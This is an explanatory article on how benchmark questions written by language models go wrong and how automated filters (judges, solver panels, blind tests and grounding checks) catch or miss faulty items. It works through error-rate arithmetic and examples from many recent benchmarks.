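# Automated quality control of model-generated benchmark questions

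## How generated questions go wrong and what a filter can do

A benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to compare AI models. For a long time, people wrote these questions or took them from exams. Now many are written by language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Few teams can read thousands of questions by hand, so they also use language models as filters to select which questions to keep.

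An item is a question together with its source material, any answer options, and its answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The generator is the model that writes the items. Filters use models as solvers, which answer an item without seeing its key, and as judges, which see the whole item, including the key, and decide whether it is sound.

### Why models write the questions

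*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% used material generated by language models.

The most obvious reason to generate benchmark questions with a model is cost. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that turns any collection of documents into a question set. The tool rebuilt seven subject sections of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, in under five minutes and for less than $2 each. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports an average cost of about $16 per run with its most expensive model, and half of the computing in a run went to testing models rather than writing questions. At these prices, a hospital or a law firm could have a benchmark made from its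 own documents, which no general exam would cover.

Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. Their questions leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers, and scores cluster near the maximum until the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. A generator can write new questions as fast as new documents appear. *YourBench* collected 7,368 documents that first appeared after 1 March 2025, too late to be in the training data of the models then available, and released more than 150,000 question-answer pairs based on them. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared generators on the quality of the benchmarks they produce, using 16,669 generated items.

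In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early large example of model-written evaluations. One set, on risks from advanced AI, has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model is inclined to seek power or wealth. Language models wrote roughly two thirds of the set, and crowd workers spot-checked the result. The model-written part shows the errors that can remain without a systematic filter. In some questions, a note such as "CORRECT" appears next to the answer given in the key. Some text contains stray markup tags, some records have options but no question, and some questions recur ten times or more. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the entire answer key was reversed.

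A simple script that looks for duplicates, empty fields and tell-tale words would catch most of these defects. It would miss the inverted keys, because those items are well formed. Finding them takes a person or model that works out what the right answer should be. Not every benchmark gets this kind of check. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets, not all of them model-written, and found that 23% reported no quality control.

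### Four kinds of fault

Newer generators rarely omit the question. Most of their faults fall into four kinds, and one invented video can illustrate all four. In it, a cook chops an onion, fries it in butter, then pours in rice and stock together.

An item has invented content when its question or key relies on something that the source does not contain. For example, an item might ask how long the cook soaked the rice, with "thirty minutes" as the key, when no one in the source soaks any rice. An item is grounded when its source supports it.

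Another item asks what the cook did to the onion before frying it. The keyed answer, "chopped it", is correct, but anyone who has cooked would guess it without watching the video. The item therefore tests general knowledge, even though the benchmark reports a score for video understanding. A judge who compares the item with the video will miss this problem because the video supports the answer.

A third item asks which fat the cook used and gives "olive oil" as the key, which is wrong. This error penalizes a model that correctly identifies the fat from the footage, and it may reward one that guesses olive oil because cooks often use it.

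Finally, an item may have no single correct answer, as when the question is what the cook added after the onion and the options include both "rice" and "stock". Multiple-choice items are prone to this because the generator must also write the distractors, or wrong options. Balepur and colleagues found this fault in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers had a language model write additional distractors, some of which were also correct. Distractors that are too easy to rule out are an equally familiar problem. In a pilot for *DisastQA*, a benchmark on disaster management, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that model-written distractors were often trivially easy, such as simple negations, and had experts rewrite them. Making distractors closer to the truth fixes the weak ones but raises the risk of a second correct answer.

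Majurski and Matuszek read 120 items that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had written from textbooks. In 111 the question was well formed and the answer correct, which leaves 7.5% faulty. The textbook passage fully supported only 104. One failure concerns the protective film on stainless steel. The passage says that chromium near the surface forms "an oxide layer", but the generator's key says "chromium oxide", and the two reviewers marked the answer incorrect. The key is correct chemistry, but it goes beyond the text, and the question asked what the text says. An answer can therefore be factually correct and still wrong for a reading test, so any count of faults depends on whether the benchmark claims to measure knowledge of the subject or reading of the text.

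Other generated sets are worse. In *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching models the contents of specialist documents, experts checked 100 test items about two technical handbooks. They called 24 ill-formed, meaning that the question or its answer was vague, incomplete or unintelligible outside its original passage. These were 9 of the 50 items on one handbook and 15 of the 50 on the other.

### One complete chain of filters

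Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a full sequence of filters in *InstructionBench*. Their benchmark tests whether models can follow the order of events in instructional videos on subjects such as cooking and bicycle repair. GPT-4 wrote ten or twenty open-ended questions per video without seeing the videos. It worked from step annotations, which are short timestamped descriptions that people had written for four existing video collections. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 then examined the questions.

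Wei and colleagues began with a blind test, in which each of the three assistants received the question without the image or video. They removed any item that at least one assistant answered correctly. They took the idea from EgoSchema, an earlier video benchmark, and made it stricter by adding assistants. The test removed between 11% and 31% of the original items. The paper gives a range for every step, presumably because the shares differed among the four collections.

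To catch invented content, the assistants next saw each question beside the step annotations and voted on whether the two were related. This vote removed 3% to 31% of questions, those that a majority found unrelated to the annotations.

The assistants then answered the questions themselves, using the annotations. If all three failed to give the expected answer, Wei and colleagues dropped the question as too tricky, which removed another 6% to 14%. They meant this step for questions that nobody could answer, but it should also catch wrong answer keys, since a competent solver will disagree with them. However, a wrong key survives if even one assistant makes the same mistake as GPT-4. The rule also drops sound questions that are too hard for all three assistants.

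In the last step, the assistants saw each question together with its annotations and answer key, and removed questions whose answers were incomplete or unspecific. This removed 11% to 37% of the questions. GPT-4 then wrote more distractors than necessary for the remaining questions, and the assistants confirmed that the chosen ones were wrong, to guard against questions with two correct answers. The finished benchmark has 5,000 questions on 713 videos.

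The chain addresses all four kinds of fault, which is more than many pipelines do, but no model in it looks at the video. The generator and the assistants all rely on the same annotations. If an annotator left out a step, a question about "the next step" will have a wrong answer key, and every assistant that reads the annotations will confirm it.

If each removal share refers to the original items, as the paper states, the low ends alone add up to 31%. These figures do not establish that the filtering was rigorous, because they do not show how many of the removed items were faulty, and Wei and colleagues give no error rate for the 5,000 that stayed. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers verify all their items, especially when the set is large or automatically generated.

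Removal rates from other pipelines are also hard to interpret. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a multiple-choice test for systems that search for documents before answering, discarded every item on which all its solvers chose the same option. This removed 70% to 85% of the items, mostly because they were too easy, but an easy item can be sound. The rate also varies with the generator. In *BenchBench*, one set of checks removed 3.5% of the items written by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those written by Qwen3-Next-80B. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, reports that its automatic checks flagged 41.6% of the items from the small model Qwen3-8B and 14.3% of those from GPT-5.4. It attributes the difference to stronger generators writing better items, and the human ratings of accepted items are consistent with this. But the compared settings seem to have differed in the verifying model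 as well as the generator, and a more lenient verifier would also flag fewer items.

### What gets through

Three quantities settle how clean a filtered benchmark is. Let e be the share of faulty items among those the generator wrote. Let a be the share of sound items that the filter passes, and b the share of faulty items that it passes. Passing a faulty item is a false acceptance, so b is the false acceptance rate. Removing a sound item is a false rejection, which happens at the rate 1 − a. The residual error rate, the share of faulty items among those that passed, is then

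residual error rate = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

The numerator counts the faulty items that pass the filter, and the denominator counts all the items that pass. Suppose 5% of 10,000 generated items are faulty (e = 5%), and the filter passes 90% of sound items (a = 90%) and 5% of faulty ones (b = 5%). Then 25 of the 500 faulty items and 8,550 of the 9,500 sound ones pass, so about 0.3% of the 8,575 items in the benchmark are faulty. The filter removes 1,425 items, two thirds of which are sound.

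That good result depends heavily on b. The table shows the results as b rises and a stays at 90%, for a generator with 5% faulty items and for one with 20%. The 20% rate is closer to what the experts found in *DKL*.

| Faulty items passed (b) | Items removed, e = 5% | Residual error, e = 5% | Items removed, e = 20% | Residual error, e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 27% | 1.4% |
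| 30% | 13.0% | 1.7% | 22% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 16% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10% | 20.0% |

The filter in the bottom row is worthless because it passes faulty and sound items equally often, which leaves the error rate unchanged. At e = 5%, it still removes 10% of the items, compared with 14.3% for the excellent filter in the top row, so it would be hard to tell the two filters apart from their removal rates alone.

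Equivalently, the odds that a surviving item is faulty equal the original odds, e/(1 − e), times b/a. A filter therefore helps only to the extent that b is smaller than a, and b differs for each kind of fault. The blind test may even increase the share of wrong answer keys. If a solver guesses the true answer to a commonsense question without the video, the test removes the question when its key is right but keeps it as "needs the video" when its key is wrong, because the guess doesn't match the key. If a blind test passed 70% of the items with correct keys and 95% of those with wrong ones, a 5% share of wrong keys would grow to 6.7%.

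If filters err independently, chaining them multiplies their pass rates. Two filters that each let through 30% of the faulty items would together let through 9%. If both miss the same faulty items, the figure stays at 30%. Chaining also removes more sound items. Four filters that each pass 90% of them, again independently, keep only 66%.

Pipelines rarely measure b, mostly because doing so takes a lot of labour. Since b is the share of faulty items that the filter passes, someone has to find faulty items first, and when e is 5%, that means reading about 2,000 unfiltered items to find 100. Overall accuracy takes much less work to estimate but can be badly misleading. If 5% of items are faulty, a filter that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but its b is 100%. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the acceptance rate among actual errors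 whenever one model checks another's work.

*DKL* is one of the exceptions. It used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge to rate each question-answer pair from 1 to 10, and the team kept only pairs rated 10. The judge removed 26% of the items for one handbook and 32% for the other. It caught about 71% of the items that the experts had called ill-formed, so b was about 29%. With these figures, the formula implies that roughly 7% of the surviving items for the first book and 13% for the second were still faulty, and that the judge had removed about one in six sound items. The estimate of b is rough because it rests on 24 faulty items, seven of which passed the filter. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 15% and 50%.

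Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured how often a filter passes faulty items and how often it rejects good ones. They generated questions from financial filings, statutes and patents, used GPT-5 Nano as the judge, and had eight researchers recheck 480 of its decisions. Half of these decisions concerned extracted facts and half concerned finished questions, and each half included 120 items the judge had passed and 120 it had rejected. Of the 120 rejected questions, only 61 were faulty. Cho and Lee accept the loss of good questions because they think a flawed question harms a benchmark more than a missing good one does. Of the 120 questions that passed, 12 (10%) were faulty, as were 8 of the 120 facts that passed.

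Cho and Lee's headline figure is lower, 4.2%, because they divide the 20 false acceptances by all 480 decisions, including rejections. Of the 240 questions that passed, 8.3% were false acceptances. Cho and Lee also report that the judge caught 83.6% of the faulty questions, which would put b, the share of faulty questions that pass, at about 16%. That estimate holds only if the judge rejects half of all questions in normal use, as it did by design in the sample. If it passed 80% of them, the same error rates among passed and rejected questions would put b at 44%.

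## Checking for invented content

Researchers usually call invented content "hallucination", but papers on generated questions use the word for several problems. An item may lack support in its source, it may be false, or other models may fail to reproduce its answer key. A check for one problem can easily miss the others.

### Three meanings of "hallucination"

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) checks for unsupported content. Its benchmark has 5,525 model-written questions about reports on conflicts, sanctions and similar subjects, and a judge compares each item with passages from the reports. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) checks for false content, in training data rather than benchmark items. Two models screen each question-answer pair for factual and common-sense errors. The generator starts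 from Wikipedia but adds related facts recalled from its training. Because these added facts have no source passage, the screening models can check them only against what they learned in their own training.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus for medical models. They had the model gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question up to eight times and dropped the question if no answer matched the answer key. They describe this step as a way to mitigate hallucinations. NVIDIA similarly uses "hallucination" to mean low agreement among repeated answers.

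An item can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, the textbook passage doesn't support the "chromium oxide" key that Majurski and Matuszek reviewed, but the key is true, and many models would presumably give the same answer.

An item can also match its source and still be false. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of claims about databases, built from an older collection of questions and database queries. In one example from the paper, a question about the oldest mayor of Seattle is paired with a query that looks up Portland by mistake. A claim based on the result is wrong even though it agrees with its source, and a model that reads the source will reproduce it.

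Finally, suppose an item about the cooking video asks how many times the cook stirs the rice. The key can be correct and visible in the video even if every solver miscounts.

In the medical corpus, gpt-oss-120b missed human-made keys about as often as model-made ones. In eight attempts, it never reached the key for 8.4% of the questions with human-made keys, and for 7.7% and 8.2% of the questions in two sets with model-made keys. If most misses came from invented content, it should have missed far fewer of the human-made keys. The comparison is not quite fair, because gpt-oss-120b also wrote the model-made questions and may reproduce its own keys more easily. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote none of them, missed 5.6% of the human-made keys and 7.2% and 6.2% of the model-made ones. A missed key is therefore some evidence of a generator's error, but most misses probably have other causes, such as difficult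 questions.

### Asking a judge whether the source supports the answer

The most direct check is to give a judge the source, the question and the recorded answer, and ask whether the source supports the answer. Solopova and colleagues split this into two ratings. Groundedness measures whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, and faithfulness measures whether the recorded answer contains only what they support.

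The split is useful because a sound question can have an invented answer. *Teaching What to Look For* (2026) describes 43,477 questions for training video-captioning models. All of them passed automatic checks for duplicates, empty answers, mismatched time ranges and similar defects. Two experts then compared 344 of them with the video frames. Of these, 343 asked about something visible, but 34 of the generated answers (9.9%) were inconsistent with the video. The team discards these answers before training, but in a benchmark they would have served as the answer keys.

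For the geopolitical benchmark, Gemma 4 wrote questions from selected passages. A search system then fetched eight passages for each question, and a model wrote the answer using only those passages. GPT-5.4, which wrote none of the questions or answers, rated each item from 1 (broken) to 3 (excellent) on six scales. It rated 6% of the items broken on groundedness and 8% broken on faithfulness.

It is hard to say how accurate these ratings are, because people disagree about them too. Three analysts rated the same 100 items, and Solopova and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

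κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching ratings, and p_e is the share that would match if each rater gave out the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The analysts reached 0.42 on groundedness and 0.30 on faithfulness, using a variant that gives partial credit for near misses. These values are low partly because most items got the top rating, which makes p_e high. GPT-5.4 matched individual analysts on 63% to 80% of ratings, roughly as often as the analysts matched one another.

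A judge seems to detect invented content better when it has a clear definition of evidence. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) uses a judge for a similar task, finding unsupported statements in audio models' answers rather than in benchmark items. The team improved the judge one component at a time and compared it with human raters after each change. The largest gain came from giving the judge a rubric for each question that defined what counts as evidence, while web search changed little.

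### A panel that answers no when unsure

To build CLAIMDB, Theologitis and colleagues ran each recorded query to get its answer, and GPT-5 wrote claims from the question and answer. Some claims follow from the answer and others contradict it. The rest are claims the database cannot settle, such as a claim that most families in a certain town choose homeschooling. Because this third group lacks support on purpose, the judges have to decide whether each claim has the right label: entailed, contradicted or not enough information.

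The panel had three judges, from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI. The team excluded OpenAI's models because models tend to prefer their own output. Each judge saw the question, the answer, the claim and its label, and had to treat the question and answer as true. It decided whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense without further context. For the deliberately unsupported claims, it also checked for a wrong category and for leaked details such as database column names. Judges had to answer "no" if they were unsure about the label, and one objection was enough to remove a claim. The panel removed about 14% of the claims, leaving 53,368.

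Theologitis and colleagues tested the panel on 150 claims that PhD annotators had checked by hand. The panel removed all four claims that the annotators considered faulty, but four is a very small sample. A panel that catches only half of all faulty claims would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. None of the four had a false label, so the test does not measure how well the panel detects false labels.

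The same test suggests that most of the removed claims were sound. Across the whole benchmark, the panel objected to the labels of 5.6% of claims. If that many labels were wrong, the annotators should have found about eight among their 150 claims, but they found none. They considered 2.7% of the claims faulty for any reason, while the panel removed about five times that share. The team says it is willing to discard borderline claims "unfairly".

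Even the strictest judges would not remove the claim about the mayor of Seattle, because they have to treat the mistaken answer as true. To limit this risk, the team drew its test sets only from a part of the older collection that other researchers have since cleaned up.

### Treating a failed answer as an invention

*AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a solver's failure to answer a question as the sign of invented content. The benchmark tests whether image generators can draw the method diagram of a research paper. Gemini 3 Flash converted each paper's method text into a graph of components and connections, then wrote multiple-choice questions from the graph, with the paper's own diagram as a reference.

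Gemini 3 Flash first answered the questions from the original diagram alone, and the team dropped papers on which it did badly. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered the questions Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong, with the method text as well as the diagram. If it also got a question wrong, the team called that question a "hallucination artifact" and removed it. Human experts reviewed the remaining questions, spending about 20 minutes per paper, and added harder ones. The finished set has 5,704 questions on 300 papers. The team does not report a removal rate for either automatic step.

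This check assumes that a model should be able to answer a question from the question's source text. But a model can also fail because the question is hard or ambiguous, so failure alone doesn't show that the question contains invented content. Wei and colleagues removed questions on nearly the same grounds but described them as too tricky.

A question can also pass because the text supports it, even though the diagram does not show the answer. When Qwen3-VL answered the finished questions from the papers' original diagrams, it got 83% right on which components were present but only 58% on how they were connected. The model got 75% right on connections in diagrams by the best image generator, so difficulty reading arrows cannot fully explain the lower score. Liao and colleagues suggest that human authors leave out components their readers take for granted. This does little harm here, because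 the benchmark measures new diagrams against the text. In a test of diagram reading, the same filter would keep questions that nobody could answer from the diagram.

### When the generator sees only a caption

Some generators of video questions, such as Wei and colleagues' pipeline, work from text alone, so any mistake in the caption or transcript passes into the items. Suppose the cook in the cooking video fries the onion in butter, but the caption says olive oil. The generator asks which fat the cook used and records "olive oil" as the key. A judge that has only the caption will follow its instructions correctly and approve the item. Someone has to look at the frames to find the error.

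For such items, b equals a in the formula from the previous section, so the check does not reduce the ratio of these items to sound ones.

*VoCap* (2025) gives real examples of errors in the captions it generated as training data. One caption describes a blue and white striped sweater as white striped. Another correctly says that a parrot is lying on the floor but leaves out that it is scratching its head. An omission like this can also lead to a bad answer key, for example if the generated question is what the parrot is doing.

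Caption errors also follow patterns. *Symbal* (2026) reports that captions in one model-written set were 13.5 times more likely to mention a nonexistent television when the image contained a desk. Questions based on those captions would repeatedly penalize models for correctly answering that there is no television.

One remedy is to correct the captions before anyone generates questions from them. For *FLARE* (2026), a benchmark for finding video clips, people reviewed captions that had low automatic quality scores or that a judge had flagged. They rewrote the defective ones, which kept those errors out of anything later built on the captions. *Omni-RGPT* (2025) automates the correction for training data. A language model breaks a caption into questions, and a second model answers them from eight frames of the video. When the answer is "definitely no", the language model rewrites the caption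 without that content. Eight frames can easily miss a brief action, and any less certain answer leaves the caption unchanged.

Other teams check the finished items. For *CodecCap* (2026), three models with access to the video answer each question. If they all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the team discards the item because it suspects the key is wrong. In less clear cases, the same models see the key and decide whether the video supports it, and the team keeps the item if at least two confirm it. A model with access to the original can also correct errors in the source text. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that saw both an image and a faulty transcription of its text recovered the correct company name, "Hosmer Supply". This works only when the image is clear.

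A model that checks frames also has to see them accurately, and it is doubtful that models can do this for long videos. *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,000 human-written, four-option questions about first-person videos of up to an hour. Gemini 3 Flash did best when answering from the video, with 59% correct on a subset of the questions. GPT-5.2 got 37% from the video but 52% from its own captions, probably in part because captioning covers a long video piece by piece, while direct input limits the number of frames. Newer models may do better, and a judge told which seconds to examine has an easier task than a solver searching an hour of footage. Still, a model with access to the frames can wrongly reject a correct answer key or approve a false one.

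The safest check is for a person to watch the video. Liang and colleagues also had people write the questions, because model-written questions can inherit the weaknesses the benchmark is meant to measure. For *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a benchmark of video with sound, an annotator compared all 2,000 items with the clips rather than the captions, so that caption errors would be visible. The annotator had to check every item to find the 63 (3.15%) that needed an edit.

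### How well judges find invented content

Much of the direct evidence on judges comes from training data. For the medical corpus, one clinician read 60 items from an early version and flagged six factual errors and, separately, four hallucinations. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then gave the same items to two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. On hallucination, Gemini's kappa with the clinician was 0.20 and Gemma's was 0.09.

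These values imply that Gemini also flagged about three items that the clinician had not, and Gemma about seven. If so, Gemini and the clinician each reported four hallucinations but agreed on only one. With so few cases, one more match would have changed the result considerably.

Percentage agreement alone would have hidden the problem. Gemini and the clinician agreed on about 90% of the items, but chance alone would produce about 88%, because both left nearly everything unflagged. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims from peer reviews, also reports 90% agreement between its automatic labels and human consensus on 300 claims, but its kappa of 0.87 implies only about 28% agreement by chance. Judges may therefore be good at deciding whether evidence supports a claim but poor at finding rare invented content in a mostly sound set.

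The medical judges did better at recognizing bad items in general. They scored each item on five clinical criteria, and the team tested a screen that rejects any item with a negative score on any of them. With Gemini as the judge, the screen caught nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, but it passed only 33 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. With Gemma, it caught eight and passed 39. A judge can apparently detect that an item is poor without correctly identifying what is wrong with it, so its hallucination flags are a bad way to count inventions, even if its overall scores are useful for filtering.

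Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, audited data used to train a chatbot's manner of replying. Each record has a scenario, a good reference reply and several "negatives", each a reply with one deliberate flaw. A small model and four human reviewers had already filtered the records. A different judge, GLM-5-Turbo, and a graduate student then looked for remaining faults, using three yes-or-no criteria for each type.

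| Type of fault | Judge: any criterion | Judge: single criteria | Human: any criterion | Human: single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 5.6% | 1.9–2.8% | 2.4% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Reference reply distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 2.4–3.2% | 3.5% | 1.1–1.4% |
| Negative gives no useful contrast | 8.8% | 2.5–4.1% | 4.9% | 1.0–2.3% |

The judge reported more faults than the human on all nine criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge is oversensitive and that the human rates are more reliable. They may be right, but the rates alone cannot establish this because they do not show whether the judge and the human flagged the same records. The medical audit suggests that a judge can both raise false alarms and miss invented content. Wang and colleagues also count all three types as hallucination, although a negative that gives no useful contrast need not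 contain anything invented. Of the three, the distorted replies come closest to being unsupported by the source.

### The cost of strict judging

Solopova and colleagues offer two versions of their benchmark. The first includes the 4,980 of 5,525 items (90%) rated at least 2 on every scale. The second includes the 3,503 items (63%) rated 3 on every scale. The judge rated the 1,477 items that appear only in the first version at least acceptable on every scale. The human analysts disagreed mainly about whether items were acceptable or good, so the stricter version depends on a distinction that people do not make consistently.

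The voting rule of a panel involves a similar choice. Suppose that each of three judges wrongly objects to 5% of sound items and misses 30% of faulty ones, and that they err independently. They examine 10,000 items, of which 500 are faulty. If one objection is enough to remove an item, as in CLAIMDB, about 14 faulty items survive and the panel discards 1,355 sound ones. If removal requires two objections, 108 faulty items survive and the panel discards only 69 sound ones. Real judges probably miss many of the same faults. If all three missed the same 30% of faulty items, 150 would survive under either rule, and the stricter rule would discard more sound items without removing any more faulty ones.

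Cho and Lee accept some loss of sound items, which makes sense when a generator can easily write replacements. But a judge who answers no when unsure will probably reject sound questions most often when their answers require several steps of inference, and least often when the answer is in a single sentence of the source. Strict grounding checks could therefore make a benchmark easier. Benchmark makers can look for this by comparing the mix of question types before and after filtering.

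## Questions that can be answered without the image or video

An item can pass every grounding check and still be useless as a visual test, like the question about the chopped onion. Grounding depends only on the source and the answer key, but a visual test also requires that solvers fail without the source. The direct way to check this is to have solvers answer the question without it.

The effect on scores can be large. *NEPTUNE* (Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 3,268 five-option questions about online videos. The model chose the right option 69% of the time from the frames alone and 52% of the time with neither frames nor sound. Random guessing would give 20%.

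### Where the answer comes from

A generator that works from a transcript will often ask about what people say, and Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023) point out in *EgoSchema* that speech does not necessarily describe what is on the screen. Human raters marked almost half of Neptune's questions as answerable from the sound alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77% from the transcript alone, better than it did from the frames. Nagrani and colleagues therefore made a visual subset of 1,171 questions, leaving out those that raters considered answerable from sound. On this subset, the model still scored about 66% from either the transcript or the frames.

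A question that can be answered without the image or video is faulty only if the benchmark claims to test vision. Searching for words such as "narrator" or "subtitle" catches obvious cases like "What does the narrator say about the rice?" It misses a question about which fat the cook used if the cook says "now some butter." Finding such questions requires a solver that has the transcript but not the frames.

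Other questions need only general knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual size of refrigerators.

The options can also reveal the answer. Nagrani and colleagues noticed that models often inferred the right option from its tone, for example when it was positive and all the distractors were negative. An option can stand out, too, because it is longer or more specific than the others. Without the video, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 52% of the Neptune questions right when it was given options, but when it had to answer in its own words, a grading model accepted only 12% of its answers. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference, and writing an answer is harder than recognizing one, but clues in the options probably helped too.

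### From one guess to three

EgoSchema has more than 5,000 five-option questions about three-minute first-person videos. Language models wrote the questions in 2023 from descriptions that people had typed while watching the videos. Mangalam and colleagues then had a language model guess each answer without those descriptions, and removed every question it got right. They acknowledged that this filter was too strict, because a model can be right by luck, but they had enough questions to accept the loss.

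They also tried the reverse, giving the model the descriptions and the options but not the question. If the distractors had nothing to do with the video, the model could pick the right option because it fits the descriptions. The model scored about 20%, which is chance, so they left this test out of the final pipeline.

Nagrani and colleagues report that a later system, MoreVQA, did well on EgoSchema without seeing the videos, even though EgoSchema's questions had been through a blind filter. For Neptune, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro rank the options and explain its ranking three times per question. They removed a question only if the model ranked the right answer first at least twice, so that one lucky guess would not remove a question.

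Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use three text-only trials in *GAMEPLAYQA*. They fill question templates with labelled events from recordings of multiplayer games, and templates can make answers predictable. They give Gemini 3 Flash only the text and remove questions on which the model "consistently achieves high accuracy", but they don't state an exact cut-off. Quality control reduced about 4,000 candidate questions to 2,365. The text-only trials presumably account for most of the removals, since the human checkers read only 120 questions.

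A different model, GPT-5 mini, then scored 29.4% on the remaining questions without video and 62.7% with it. Some of the questions are true-or-false, where a guess is right half the time, so 29.4% may be little better than chance. GPT-5 mini's low score without video is stronger evidence that the questions require the video than a low score from Gemini 3 Flash would be, because the filter had already removed the questions that Gemini 3 Flash could guess.

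### How many good questions lucky guesses remove

Suppose a question really needs the video, so that a blind solver can only pick an option at random. With four options, each guess is right with probability p = 1/4. If the solver makes three independent guesses, the chances that the filter removes the question are

at least one correct: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 37/64 ≈ 58%

at least two correct: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 10/64 ≈ 16%

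all three correct: p³ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Removing a question after a single correct guess would therefore discard more than half of the good questions. Requiring three correct guesses almost eliminates this loss but lets through more questions that contain a cue. The table also includes a case where a cue lets the solver guess correctly 60% of the time.

| Chance that one guess is correct | Removed if one of three is correct | Removed if two are correct | Removed if all three are correct |
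|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (eight options, no cue) | 33% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% (five options, no cue) | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 25% (four options, no cue) | 58% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 60% (a cue) | 94% | 65% | 22% |

The rule of two is a reasonable compromise for four or five options. With eight options, even the strictest rule would discard a third of the good questions instead of more than half. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark with human-written questions, uses eight options partly to reduce successful guessing. But a generator has to write seven distractors for each question, which gives it more chances to write one that is also correct.

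Real guesses are rarely independent. If a model always picks the same option, it will be right in all three trials or in none. With four options, all three rules would then remove 25% of the good questions. Repeating the question to one model therefore protects good questions less than the table suggests. Shuffling the options between trials should help, because some models favour a position. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) had models choose the better of two answers about videos, then choose again with the order swapped. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the same position both times in 47.5% of cases.

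### Blind tests without options

A solver that has to write its answer will rarely get it right by guessing. Islam and Song use written answers in their benchmark for models that judge answers about long videos. Gemini 3 Flash writes each question and its answer key from the footage. Each question combines evidence from two segments in a collection of about 100 hours, and its key is several paragraphs long.

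Two separate tests check whether a question can be answered from speech or from general knowledge alone. In the transcript test, Gemini 3 Flash receives the transcripts of the relevant segments, mixed with passages from another video in the same playlist. GPT-5.4 mini compares its answer with the key, and the question is removed if they match. In the knowledge test, the solver receives only the question. Gemini 3 Flash answers first, and GPT-5.4 checks its answer against the key. If they match, GPT-5.4 mini also answers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, and the question is removed only if both answers match the key. The solver and the checker always come from different companies, so no model checks an answer from its own family.

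When the answer key is long, a text-only answer may get the main point right but leave out several visual details, and the checker may mark it as not matching. The question would then be kept even though much of it can be answered without the video.

The benchmark also needs wrong answers for the judges to compare with the right one. Gemini 3 Flash writes four, adding increasingly severe visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. To check whether the text alone reveals these errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each try to rank all five answers without the video. Islam and Song discard the set only if both models recover the complete intended order. This rule is lenient, because a set still passes if both models identify the right answer but one of them swaps two wrong ones.

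In the finished benchmark, removing either the frames or the transcript lowered the judges' accuracy by only 2 to 7 percentage points. A small loss without frames could mean that the text still contains cues or that the judges made little use of the frames. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that strong judges got wrong and found that in about 61% of them, the search system had never retrieved the decisive footage.

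### The gates of GRAPE-Bench

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks. It tests how well models understand videos degraded by rain, blur and similar effects. Its synthetic part has 10,841 groups of three questions, which a generator writes from sampled frames of the undamaged videos. Each group must pass a series of automatic checks, or gates, four of which concern whether the questions need visual evidence.

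The wording gate runs first, before the generator writes any distractors. It checks for references to narration, other audio or external subtitles. For the cooking video, it would reject a question about what the cook says while adding the rice.

Once the options exist and a format check has passed, the next step compares the stated answers with sampled frames, without a transcript. Leaving out the transcript makes this grounding check stricter, because the frames can't support an answer that occurs only in speech.

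In the text-only gate, a model answers the question without seeing the video or the answer options. This should catch the question about the chopped onion.

The distractor gate then checks that all the options are the same kind of thing and are plausible to someone who has not seen the video. If the question is which fat the cook used, the gate would accept "butter", "olive oil" and "lard" but reject "a wooden spoon".

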